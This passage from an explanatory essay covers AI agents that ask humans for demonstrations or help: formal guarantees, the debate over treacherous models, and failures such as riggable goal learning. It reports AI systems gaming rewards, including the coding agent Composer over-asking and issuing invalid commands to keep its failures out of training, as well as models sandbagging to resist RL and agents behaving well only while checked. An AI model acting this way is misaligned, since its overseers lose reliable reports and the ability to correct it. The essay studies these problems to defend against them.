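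A demonstrator who knows the way to Heaven solves this problem with one answer. In a longer task, the agent also has to recognise which of its many ordinary-looking steps to ask about.

### An imitator that acts only where its models agree

The learner that Cohen and colleagues tried out on an imaginary travel agency comes with proofs for an environment that never restarts. The demonstrator may act at random, and both the demonstrator and the environment may depend on everything that has happened so far. At each step, the learner does the following:

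1. It gives every candidate model of the demonstrator a weight, its posterior probability given the answers so far. The learner's own actions don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action.
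4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the learner asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose three models of the kart player at the pillar have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and put the chance of going left at 0.6, 0.5 and 0. With α = 0.1, the third model drops out, because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1. The lowest probabilities among the remaining models are 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, which add up to 0.9, so the kart asks the other 10% of the time. With α = 0.01, the third model stays and the lowest probability for left falls to 0, so the kart asks 60% of the time.

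The minimum makes the learner safe. As long as the true model is in the top set, the learner can't choose any action on its own more often than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action the demonstrator would never take.

Cohen and colleagues prove several bounds. Let w be the weight of the true model before any answers, A the number of possible actions, and θ the probability of asking at a given step.

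- **Asking.** The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³.
- **Losing the true model.** The chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most α/w.
- **Unlikely events.** If an event is very unlikely when the demonstrator acts the whole time, there is also a limit on how likely the learner is to cause it while the true model stays in the top set. The limit falls to zero as the demonstrator's own probability does, but only slowly.

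A finite sum of cubes means the learner asks less and less often, though it may never stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the learner would still make around 360 requests in the first 32,768 steps and more after that.

The bound on unlikely events depends on the bound on asking, because the demonstrator acts whenever the learner asks, and this adds to the chance of each action. Suppose the demonstrator takes some action 10% of the time, the learner takes it by itself 10% of the time, and the learner asks 20% of the time. The total chance of the action is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.12, slightly above the demonstrator's. Over many steps, these excesses multiply.

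The designers have to choose α without knowing w. To keep the true model with at least 99.9% probability, they need α to be a thousand times smaller than w. But each tenfold cut in α makes the bound on asking a thousand times looser.

### Putting the travel agency into the theorem

In the travel-agency example, Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴. A client quits once the recommendations they have received fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than their own. No client quit in any of the 20 runs, but with so few runs, the true chance of losing a client during a run could still be as high as about 14%.

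The average of 487 requests in 32,768 steps is an ask rate of 1.5%. But a client needs a recommendation at only three steps in eight, and at the others every model predicts that the travel agent will do nothing. The ask rate was about 4% of recommendations.

After 1,000 steps of one run, the learner was still very cautious. The leading model assigned a probability of 0.22 to a particular recommendation for the second client, while a model about four million times less plausible assigned it 0.11. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the less plausible model was still in the top set, so the learner made the recommendation by itself with a probability of only 0.11.

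Each model assigns one of three probabilities to each of 12 features, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, models. If they all start with equal weight, which fits the posterior weights that Cohen and colleagues report, the chance of ever losing the true model is at most 531,441 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 190 million.

The bound on asking is useless here. There are 17 possible actions, the 16 combinations of features and doing nothing, so the bound is

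17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10⁴² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰

A learner that asked at every step would reach only 32,768. The bound on unlikely events is equally uninformative, because it falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator, written as a decimal, would start with more than 10¹⁹ zeros.

A rough calculation comes much closer to the observed number. To drop a rival model, the learner needs odds of about 10¹⁴ to 1 against it, which is 46.5 doublings. Suppose the travel agent says yes to a feature a third of the time, and the rival model predicts yes two thirds of the time. Each no doubles the odds against the rival, and each yes halves them. Since no comes up twice as often, the odds double once every three answers on average. Reaching 46.5 doublings therefore takes about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three.

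In this estimate, the number of requests grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting α to 10⁻¹⁵ would add about 30 requests, while the theorem's bound would become a thousand times larger. But the estimate assumes that almost any answer can reveal that a rival model is wrong. The theorem also has to cover models that match the demonstrator perfectly until one particular step, and answers before that step give no evidence against them.

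### Asking rarely is not safe in general

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a posterior. The payoff of each action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs. Even a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps gives only a 37% chance of surviving the run. Regret is the demonstrator's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

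One assumption, called local generalisation, does help the agent: if the demonstrator's action was safe in one state, it is nearly as safe in a similar state. Formally, using the demonstrator's action from state s′ in state s changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two states, for some constant L. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably need much the same treatment.

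Even with this assumption, they prove that any agent whose ask rate falls to zero can face a task in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the demonstrator would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the range of possible states, from 0 to 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict the safe action in the next.

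Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent makes 1,000 requests in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections then contain no answers, so the agent can only guess there. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds 1 in 40,000 to the danger on average, so the expected total is 11.25, and the chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

No single mistake in this example is serious. The agent fails because it repeats tiny risks hundreds of thousands of times without learning about them. The construction must have more sections than requests but fewer than steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each risk would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would have a good chance of survival.

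### When the demonstrator's rule is simple enough to learn

The impossible cases arise only when the demonstrator's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting the demonstrator to a class of policies that the agent knows in advance. They measure the complexity of this class by its Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even an ideal learner before it has worked out the right policy. If the states come from distributions that aren't too concentrated, rather than being picked precisely by an opponent, the class only has to meet the weaker requirement of a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of actions.

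The 2025 paper turns the method into a general recipe that works with any suitable learner:

1. A standard learner proposes an action. It also asks the demonstrator at random moments, so that it gets answers even where it is confident.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier state in which it asked because the state was unfamiliar and the demonstrator chose the same action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold, or there is none, the agent asks and copies the answer.
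4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random requests keep the number of mistakes low, and the check for similar states limits the harm from each one. Suppose each state is a single number between 0 and 1, the Littlestone dimension is 1, and L is 1. For a run of a million steps, the recipe uses about 31,600 random requests and a threshold of 0.001. The learner then makes at most 32 mistakes on average. Each adds at most 0.001 to the danger, so together they add at most 0.032, or 3.2%. For a run of a billion steps, the limit on added danger and the share of steps with a random request both fall to about 0.56%.

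This guarantee is stronger than most in learning theory. Ordinary guarantees allow total losses to grow as long as the average loss per step shrinks, so any number of disasters could occur over a long enough run. Here the total danger goes to zero as the planned length of the run increases.

The trouble is how quickly the bound weakens when a state needs more than one number. With n numbers, the share of steps with a request shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. The table ignores constant factors, which would usually make matters worse:

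| Numbers per state | Share of steps with a request, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 23 | 75% | 10⁹⁶ |

Firouzkouhi and colleagues tested CRSAIL on simulated robots whose states were described by up to 23 numbers, and it asked far less often than the bound allows. The bound has to cover agents that wander through every part of the state space, whereas a robot doing a real task stays in a small part of it.

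### From survival to reward

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still be useless. Plaut and colleagues therefore also prove that an agent with the survival guarantee earns nearly as much reward as the demonstrator in an environment with irreversible steps and no resets.

The two are linked because the agent never observes the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. Its guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of danger that satisfies local generalisation. The proof picks a definition based on where each action is likely to lead. An agent that is safe by that definition rarely ends up anywhere the demonstrator wouldn't have gone, so it has much the same opportunities to earn reward as the demonstrator.

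The regret in this result may grow with the length of the run, but more slowly than the run itself, which still limits irreversible mistakes. If each state is described by a single number and the agent can earn up to 1 point per step, the bound for a million steps is on the order of 31,600 points. A fall into Hell at the start could lose the agent up to a million points, so the chance of one can be at most about 3%, again ignoring constants.

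Vanessa Kosoy had proved a related guarantee in 2019 for what she calls delegative reinforcement learning. Plaut and colleagues explain that, unlike their own agent, Kosoy's works with a finite number of states and has to compute a posterior over a finite number of hypotheses about its environment. Its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, so the bound is of little use for a robot that never sees exactly the same state twice.

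In return, Kosoy's agent can do better than its demonstrator. If the demonstrator is a cautious surgeon who never does anything fatal but chooses the best technique in only 1% of cases, the agents of Cohen and of Plaut and their colleagues aim to match the surgeon, while Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward. It needs only a demonstrator who always acts safely and has some chance of taking the best action. In comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), an Alignment Forum post about the imitator, Kosoy adds that the demonstrator may occasionally take an unsafe action, provided this is much rarer than taking the best one.

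### Doing only what the demonstrator might do

Another way to go beyond the demonstrator is to train the agent on a reward but keep it close to a policy people trust. Developers of language models commonly do this by subtracting from the reward a penalty for departing from a base policy, a model trained to predict human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can fail if the base policy only imitates the people it learned from.

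The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's policy π from the base policy β:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a))

If the base policy gives an action a probability of zero, an agent that ever takes it incurs an infinite penalty. But a good imitator rarely gives any action a probability of zero. Suppose the people it imitates never take some harmful action, and the imitator, having seen limited data, gives that action a probability of 0.5%. The imitator is still an excellent copy by the usual measure. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, yet it takes the harmful action once in 200 tries on average, and its divergence from the people is infinite.

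An agent that seeks reward can make this much worse by amplifying such leftover possibilities. In a new kind of situation, a careful imitator must assign some probability to people switching to a simple pattern of behaviour it hasn't seen before. The agent incurs a penalty once for starting the pattern. After that, the imitator predicts more of the same, so continuing adds almost no penalty.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable model and favours short programs. When something unprecedented happens, some policy can get nearly the highest possible reward with a small penalty. The penalty depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the goal and the event. More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new, and it does so extremely slowly.

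They also tested the idea with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the happier the student's replies sounded. Mixtral itself played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence for each conversation of 256 tokens, or pieces of text. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

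When the teacher was allowed to diverge from the base policy by 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that scored the replies gave an empty one a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. Ten nats is enough to allow behaviour that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the base policy, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

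GPT-3.5 chose the untrained base model's transcripts over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. This supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple behaviour with little KL divergence from the base model. The theorem also requires that the best way to earn a reward is generally simple, which these results don't show. The experiment involved seven training runs on one small task.

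Cohen and colleagues propose using the 2022 imitator as the base policy, which they sum up as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in its top set gives it. As long as the true model is in that set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The penalty for departing from the imitator is therefore at least as large as the penalty for departing from the demonstrator, and the agent cannot take an action that the demonstrator never takes.

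Sometimes no action passes this test, and the agent has to ask. The rule could also stop it from finding good plans that no person would think of. No one knows how to compute the minimum for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models in it might leave out the same possibility.

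### Could a treacherous model hide among the candidates?

The learner in these proofs searches a huge collection of programs for ones that predict the demonstrator. Some researchers worry that such a program could contain something like an agent with its own goals. The program might predict correctly for years to gain influence, then make one false prediction when acting on it would be disastrous. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn. Evan Hubinger coined the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making sure that what a training process finds pursues the intended goal.

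In a 2021 post, Michael Cohen, lead author of the imitator paper, presented asking for a demonstration when models disagree as a solution, in theory, to treacherous models. When a treacherous model finally makes its false prediction, it disagrees with the true model. If the true model is in the top set, it gives the harmful action a low probability, so the minimum probability across the set is also low. The learner asks the demonstrator, and the answer counts heavily against the treacherous model.

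Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked how many requests this would take. The rivals in the travel-agency example make wrong predictions all the time, but a treacherous model does so only once. If there are many treacherous models and each errs at a different moment, the learner may need a separate request for each. The total then grows with the ratio of the treacherous models' prior probability to the true model's. Christiano thought it quite possible that describing the intended model would take 100 bits more than describing a treacherous one, which would make the ratio about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰.

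Cohen replied that the true model should be the simpler of the two, because a treacherous model has to compute both the right prediction and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a much longer one and run it, and writing out the longer one directly would take more bits.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether treacherous models would spread out their attacks. Cohen argued that they have no reason to, because each model pursues only its own success, and using up the demonstrator's patience would help only whichever models were left. Christiano replied that a capable model would avoid attacking when many others were attacking and the learner was sure to ask for a demonstration. If a billion such models faced a learner limited to a billion requests, he argued, the damage would be at least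 as bad as the billionth-best opportunity allowed.

Cohen answered that the learner asks because its models disagree, so a model can't avoid triggering a request by waiting for a time when the learner isn't asking. That seems right as long as the learner can make every request it needs to. Christiano's objection concerns the case where it can't, and the theorem doesn't limit the number of requests to what a person could answer.

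Hubinger objected that the proof assumed a perfectly rational model, but withdrew the objection after realising that the assumption concerned the training process. He then suggested that treacherous models might cooperate by predicting correctly until they had pushed the true model out of the top set, then attacking together. Cohen replied that this can't happen if α is low enough.

Another commenter, Koen Holtman, gave an example that shows how low that is. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ equally plausible models and α is 10⁻⁴. The top set then holds only 10,000 of them, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If α is below 10⁻¹⁰, every model stays in. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees nothing when α is 10⁻⁴ because α/w is then a million.

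Hubinger's more lasting objection was that engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which settles on one network without comparing all the plausible alternatives. If that network is treacherous, it doesn't help that one of the alternatives is better. Training several networks may not help either, because networks from the same process tend to make the same mistakes. Cohen agreed that an ensemble's errors could be correlated and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

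Kosoy largely defended the approach. She pointed out that the problem exists even for a perfect Bayesian reasoner, so solving it there is progress. The lack of good mathematical models of deep learning, she said, is a separate difficulty. She also sketched a simpler rule for a demonstrator who never acts at random and chooses between two actions. Suppose the treacherous models have a total prior probability of at most ε and the true model has at least δ. The learner acts only if the models that favour one action outweigh those that favour the other by more than ε, so the treacherous models can't change which action has more support.

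Christiano accepted that this settled the number of requests in that simple case, and that ε/δ was the quantity that mattered. If ε is 1% and δ is one in a million, the ratio is 10,000, which a patient demonstrator could manage. But he still thought there was a significant chance that the real ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

Kosoy also worried that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one is acceptable under a harmless model. She added that a malicious program might do harm through the physical side effects of running it, such as the signals a computer gives off. Asking for a demonstration when the models disagree would not prevent this harm, because the program could cause it without making any false prediction.

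### What the proofs take for granted

All these guarantees assume realisability, meaning that the true demonstrator is among the candidates. Suppose the travel agent says yes to some feature half the time, but the candidate models only include probabilities of one third, two thirds and one. In the long run, her answers favour neither of the first two models. Their relative odds drift at random, and it takes about 2,200 answers for one to fall behind by a factor of 10¹⁴. The learner then drops that model and stops asking about the feature because its remaining models agree. Since it learns only from answers, it may never discover that it settled on the wrong probability.

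Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realisability is infeasible in many contexts. They think a good approximation to the demonstrator would plausibly be enough if it also rarely causes bad events, but they do not prove this. Plaut and colleagues do not need a prior over the candidates, but their policy class must still contain the demonstrator's policy, and that policy must not change.

The agents of Plaut and colleagues must also measure similarity between states, as the distance to the nearest relevant answer, though they don't need to know how to represent a state or what L is. Plaut concedes in his research agenda that measuring this distance perfectly is unrealistic. If an agent underestimates the distance to a state it knows, it will act when it should ask.

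Local generalisation also gives a weaker guarantee when a small difference matters a great deal. Suppose a vase on the counter moves the robot's representation of the kitchen by only 0.01, but raises the danger of its usual movement from 0 to 50%. L must then be at least 50, which makes the bound on total danger at least 50 times looser than with L = 1. A better representation would put the kitchens with and without the vase far apart, but building one requires already knowing that vases matter. The detectors that missed the coin in CoinRun had a similar problem. Without local generalisation, however, the agent might have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even for a class of policies with a finite VC dimension.

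Neither method can be used directly on large systems because both require too much computation. The travel-agency learner can handle half a million models because its 12 features are independent, so it needs only three weights for each feature. A model of a person's behaviour doesn't have this structure. The algorithm in the 2024 paper keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the class. With a VC dimension of 10, one number per state and a million steps, the proof allows for about 10⁵⁶ policies in that approximation. The 2025 recipe can use any learner with a suitable guarantee, so it could use a faster one.

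Finally, asking for help requires someone who can answer. Plaut describes a 2026 result with Liaw for an agent that has no demonstrator but can always abstain, for example by doing nothing, and receive zero reward. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar states and tries it in slightly less familiar ones, abstaining wherever the state is too strange or the policy has done badly. Its average loss per step, compared with the best choice between acting and abstaining, goes to zero. The proof assumes that rewards change gradually as states become less familiar, and that states arrive independently of what the agent does. It also assumes that abstaining is safe, but doing nothing is unsafe for a car in the middle of a motorway.

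## When the learner or the demonstrator corrupts the data

The guarantees for agents that ask for demonstrations assume that the agent follows its asking rule and that the demonstrator answers well. Both assumptions can fail even if the agent measures its uncertainty perfectly. If asking more or less often raises the agent's reward, training can teach it to do so whether or not it needs help. People also give wrong answers, especially in the strange situations that an uncertain agent asks about.

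### What a charge for each request teaches

An agent that only copies its demonstrator cannot gain reward by asking more or less often. It has an incentive to change how often it asks when designers train the asking rule by reinforcement learning, as Trinh and colleagues did in CoinRun, or when a takeover by the demonstrator counts towards the agent's own success.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for making coffee. In some state it succeeds 80% of the time alone, while the demonstrator always succeeds, so asking for a demonstration adds 2 points on average. If the penalty for asking is less than 2 points, the robot learns to ask every time it reaches that state. If the penalty is higher, it learns never to ask there, even when the demonstration would teach it something, just as it asks under the lower penalty even when the demonstration would teach it nothing.

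The penalty for asking does more harm when the reward leaves out something the owner cares about. Suppose a vase is in the robot's way, and the robot correctly estimates a one-in-three chance that its owner would mind if it broke. If the reward counts only coffee, pushing past the vase earns 10 points, and asking first earns 10 minus the penalty. Training then teaches the robot not to ask about the vase, however accurate its uncertainty is.

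Designers can avoid this by fixing the asking rule themselves and training only the policy on reward. The resulting rule is often weaker, as Danesh and colleagues found in their comparison. Reward can still affect a fixed rule indirectly if the uncertainty score comes from the same network as the policy.

### Asking the parent with the convenient answer

An agent can also learn to choose its questions to get particular answers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. They turned this example into a small grid world and trained agents on it with Q-learning.

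The agent starts next to a pile of money, a stethoscope and its father. Its mother is two squares away. If the right career is banker, reaching the money earns 10 points, and if it is doctor, reaching the stethoscope earns 1. Each step costs 0.1. The first parent the agent asks settles which career it counts as right, and until it asks, it counts both as equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared the agent with a second one whose goal is always whatever the mother would say:

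| What the parents would say | What the agent does | Its own count | By the mother's answer | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say doctor, asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would earn the agent 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points. If it never asks, the money still counts for half, which gives 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. So the agent doesn't ask, although it has learned what the answer would be.

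When the parents disagree, the agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows. It loses 0.4 points on the trip, but without it the money would only count for half. In the last case, the agent asks the father because he is closer. He and the mother disagree half the time, and when they do, the agent earns nothing by her standard and loses 0.3 points for the three steps it takes. Its average therefore falls to ½ × 5.2 − ½ × 0.3 = 2.45.

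The agent is uncertain what its parents will say only in the last case, so better uncertainty estimates would not help in the other two. The problem is that the agent's own actions determine what it counts as the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent can change, on average, which goal it ends up with.

Preventing that isn't always enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program is rewarded for a white win or a black win, to match the side it will play. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. It does this because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the average doesn't change.

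Their remedy is to define the goal by what the agent would have heard if it had followed a fixed default plan, such as walking straight to the mother. The agent can then discover its goal but can't influence it. This requires designers to define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. It also makes later corrections difficult, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

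### Selecting the agents that shape their own data

An agent can exploit its influence on its data without planning ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that a learner's behaviour causes in its inputs. DAgger depends on such changes, since each new policy reaches new states. They become a problem when a learner improves its score by making its inputs easier instead of getting better at the task.

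One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts one point from the next. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 per step, while always defecting averages −½. The researchers trained agents to maximize only the current reward, so an agent that behaves as intended should defect.

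Agents trained by a simple gradient method defected. But many cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which runs a group of learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to cooperate improves its own later situation, so it scores well and gets copied. Selection favoured this long-term strategy even though each learner's own training still gave no weight to future rewards. A simple Q-learning agent also kept cooperating in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show, so selection isn't the only cause.

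Designers make a similar selection by hand when they train several asking agents and keep the one with the highest score and the fewest requests. Suppose one kart policy stays on an easy part of the track and another often reaches the difficult bridge. The first would need less help and agree with the player more often, so the designers could keep it even if it drives no better.

To counter this, Krueger and colleagues rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each inherits a situation another created. Rotation lowered cooperation to nearly the level without selection in most versions of the test, but cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some small populations. Rotation failed in a simulated news recommender, where selection had sped up changes in both the readers' interests and the mix of readers. It also needs many parallel copies, which are expensive for physical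 robots. A cheaper check is to compare all the agents on the same set of labelled states, including the bridge, but someone has to choose and label those states.

### Language models trained on their users' reactions

Composer, a commercial coding agent made by the software company Cursor, is a real example of an agent that made requests for the wrong reason. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on its users' reactions. The company can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes to the user's code.

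At one point, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Its developer wants it to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too much. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Staff noticed the trend and changed the reward.

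Composer had also learned to keep its failures out of the training data. The company originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Composer then started issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. The company fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

Jackson and colleagues describe the model as recognising that it could escape punishment, but ordinary reinforcement could produce both habits without that insight. They also do not report how often either happened. Still, the case shows that an agent can ask too much as well as too little when its reward depends on asking. Monitoring caught the excess questions, but this works only if someone tracks the right rate, and users may already have the faulty version by the time the problem is found.

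An agent might also influence the people whose answers it learns from. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models that compete for an audience's approval, suggests that such models could gradually shape the preferences by which people judge them. The study used feedback from simulated audiences, and it notes that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) also relies on simulated users. It argues that at least a small minority of real people give similarly exploitable feedback. For example, some users reward a model for agreeing with them, and others approve of a response before its bad effects appear.

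An agent that asks people to approve its plans could similarly learn to present a bad plan persuasively. A second person could check for this by choosing an action without seeing the plan, but that takes the effort that asking for approval was meant to save.

### Agents that hide their uncertainty

A more serious objection is that an agent with the wrong goal might know that it should ask and choose not to. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. But he sees asking as part of the training that aligns agents, not as a way to catch misaligned ones after deployment. If designers make the agent uncertain about its true objective, it has a reason to ask, because it can learn more about that objective from the answers.

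This reply depends on how the answers determine the objective. The agent in the career example is also uncertain about its goal, yet it avoids asking when the answer would make its goal harder to achieve. An agent has the incentive Plaut describes only if it treats the answer as evidence about a goal that its own choices can't change.

The reply also assumes that training takes effect before the agent settles on a wrong goal and starts to resist. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, fine-tuned language models to underperform on certain tasks. The models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities on those tasks. The researchers had built in the resistance, so the result doesn't show that it arises naturally. They also found that current models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about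 their training.

Plaut's example of the approach is the agent from his theoretical work, which asks for help when a state is too far from those it knows. The algorithm fixes that rule, so the agent cannot misreport anything. That guarantee does not extend to a large neural network that produces both the action and the uncertainty score.

Designers can look for hidden mistakes by having a person label randomly chosen steps at which the agent didn't ask. If the agent acts wrongly at 1% of those steps, the person needs to label 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. A person who can answer 20 requests an hour and uses five of those for checks would need about 60 hours, or about 600 if the agent is wrong at only 0.1% of the steps.

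The checks work best on saved recordings, because an agent that notices a live check can behave well until the check ends. But a check on a recording comes too late to prevent the mistakes it finds. It also can't detect an agent that behaves well throughout the recorded period and plans to act differently later.

### When the demonstrator gives a wrong answer

A demonstrator can also give a wrong answer to an honest request. A driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus in Texas and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the worker in Michigan replied "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) dates the incident to 12 January and describes the findings as preliminary.

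The car was right to stop, but the answer replaced this safe action with a dangerous one. If a learner stored the answer as a demonstration, it would also become more likely to pass the next bus. Because agents tend to ask in unusual situations, the training data may contain few correct examples of similar situations to outweigh the mistake.

A second demonstrator can catch many such errors. Suppose each person gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two people then disagree 18% of the time. If a third person settles each disagreement, the final answer is wrong 2.8% of the time. Each request needs 2.18 answers on average, so a team that could handle 20 requests an hour with one answer each can handle only about nine.

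The calculation is too optimistic if people make mistakes for the same reason. Two workers who look at the same blurred image may both miss the bus's signals. Showing them the preceding seconds of video could help, but it would delay the answer.

### When many agents ask at once

Distribution shift can affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. The surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

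Suppose 100 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. One person can answer them all in 50 minutes. If a power cut makes each car ask ten times an hour, 1,000 requests arrive in an hour and the person can answer only 120. The remaining 880 would take more than seven hours. Staffing based on an ordinary day is therefore inadequate when the cars most need help.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Some of the taxis were also blocking each other, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Helping each car separately may not clear such a jam, because some cars have to move before others can.

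Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, but it also means the cars make more of these decisions alone. The company could instead keep more staff ready and rehearse for sudden surges, but it would have to pay people who have little to do on most days.

Late answers can also put errors into the training data. If the kart's player reacts in 0.4 seconds and the system records five images a second, each steering action belongs with the image recorded two steps earlier. A learner that pairs the action with the current image will learn to turn too late. The system can check for this by recording which image the player was responding to, though that is hard to determine exactly when steering is continuous.

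### Demonstrators who change their minds

A demonstrator may also start doing the task differently. Unlike covariate shift, this changes the right action in a familiar state. An agent that measures only how unfamiliar a state is, or how much its networks disagree, may not detect the change.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, present ConformalDAgger, which checks the agent's predictions against the demonstrator's latest answers. The robot places an interval around each action it predicts. When the demonstrator gives an answer, the system updates the interval's half-width q:

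q ← q + (γ/p)(err − α)

Here err is 1 if the demonstrator's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses the designer will accept, γ sets the size of the update, and p is the probability of receiving an answer at that step. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 1, a miss adds 0.009 to q and a hit subtracts 0.001, so the interval stays about the same size if one answer in ten is a miss. If the demonstrator changes strategy, many misses in a row make the interval grow, and the robot asks when it becomes too wide.

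In a simulated test, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and the program acting as demonstrator changed the goal in the fifth round. With ConformalDAgger, the demonstrator answered at about 60% of steps in that round, up from about 20%. With EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement between networks, the share stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed at most 40% of the demonstrator's actions when the goal changed, while EnsembleDAgger's missed all of them. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was closer to the demonstrator's new behaviour than EnsembleDAgger's. When the robot's starting position changed instead of the goal, the two methods performed similarly.

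Zhao and colleagues also tested ConformalDAgger on a physical robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. A person first gave 50 demonstrations with a straight stroke and then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for much more help after the switch, and the retrained robot made a clearer zigzag than robots trained with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger.

Much of this success depends on answers that the robot didn't request. In both tests, the demonstrator also stepped in at random on about 20% of the steps, so the robot could discover the change even where it was confident. These random answers are an effective check on a changing demonstrator, but at one decision a second, they would total about 720 an hour, roughly 36 times the budget of 20.

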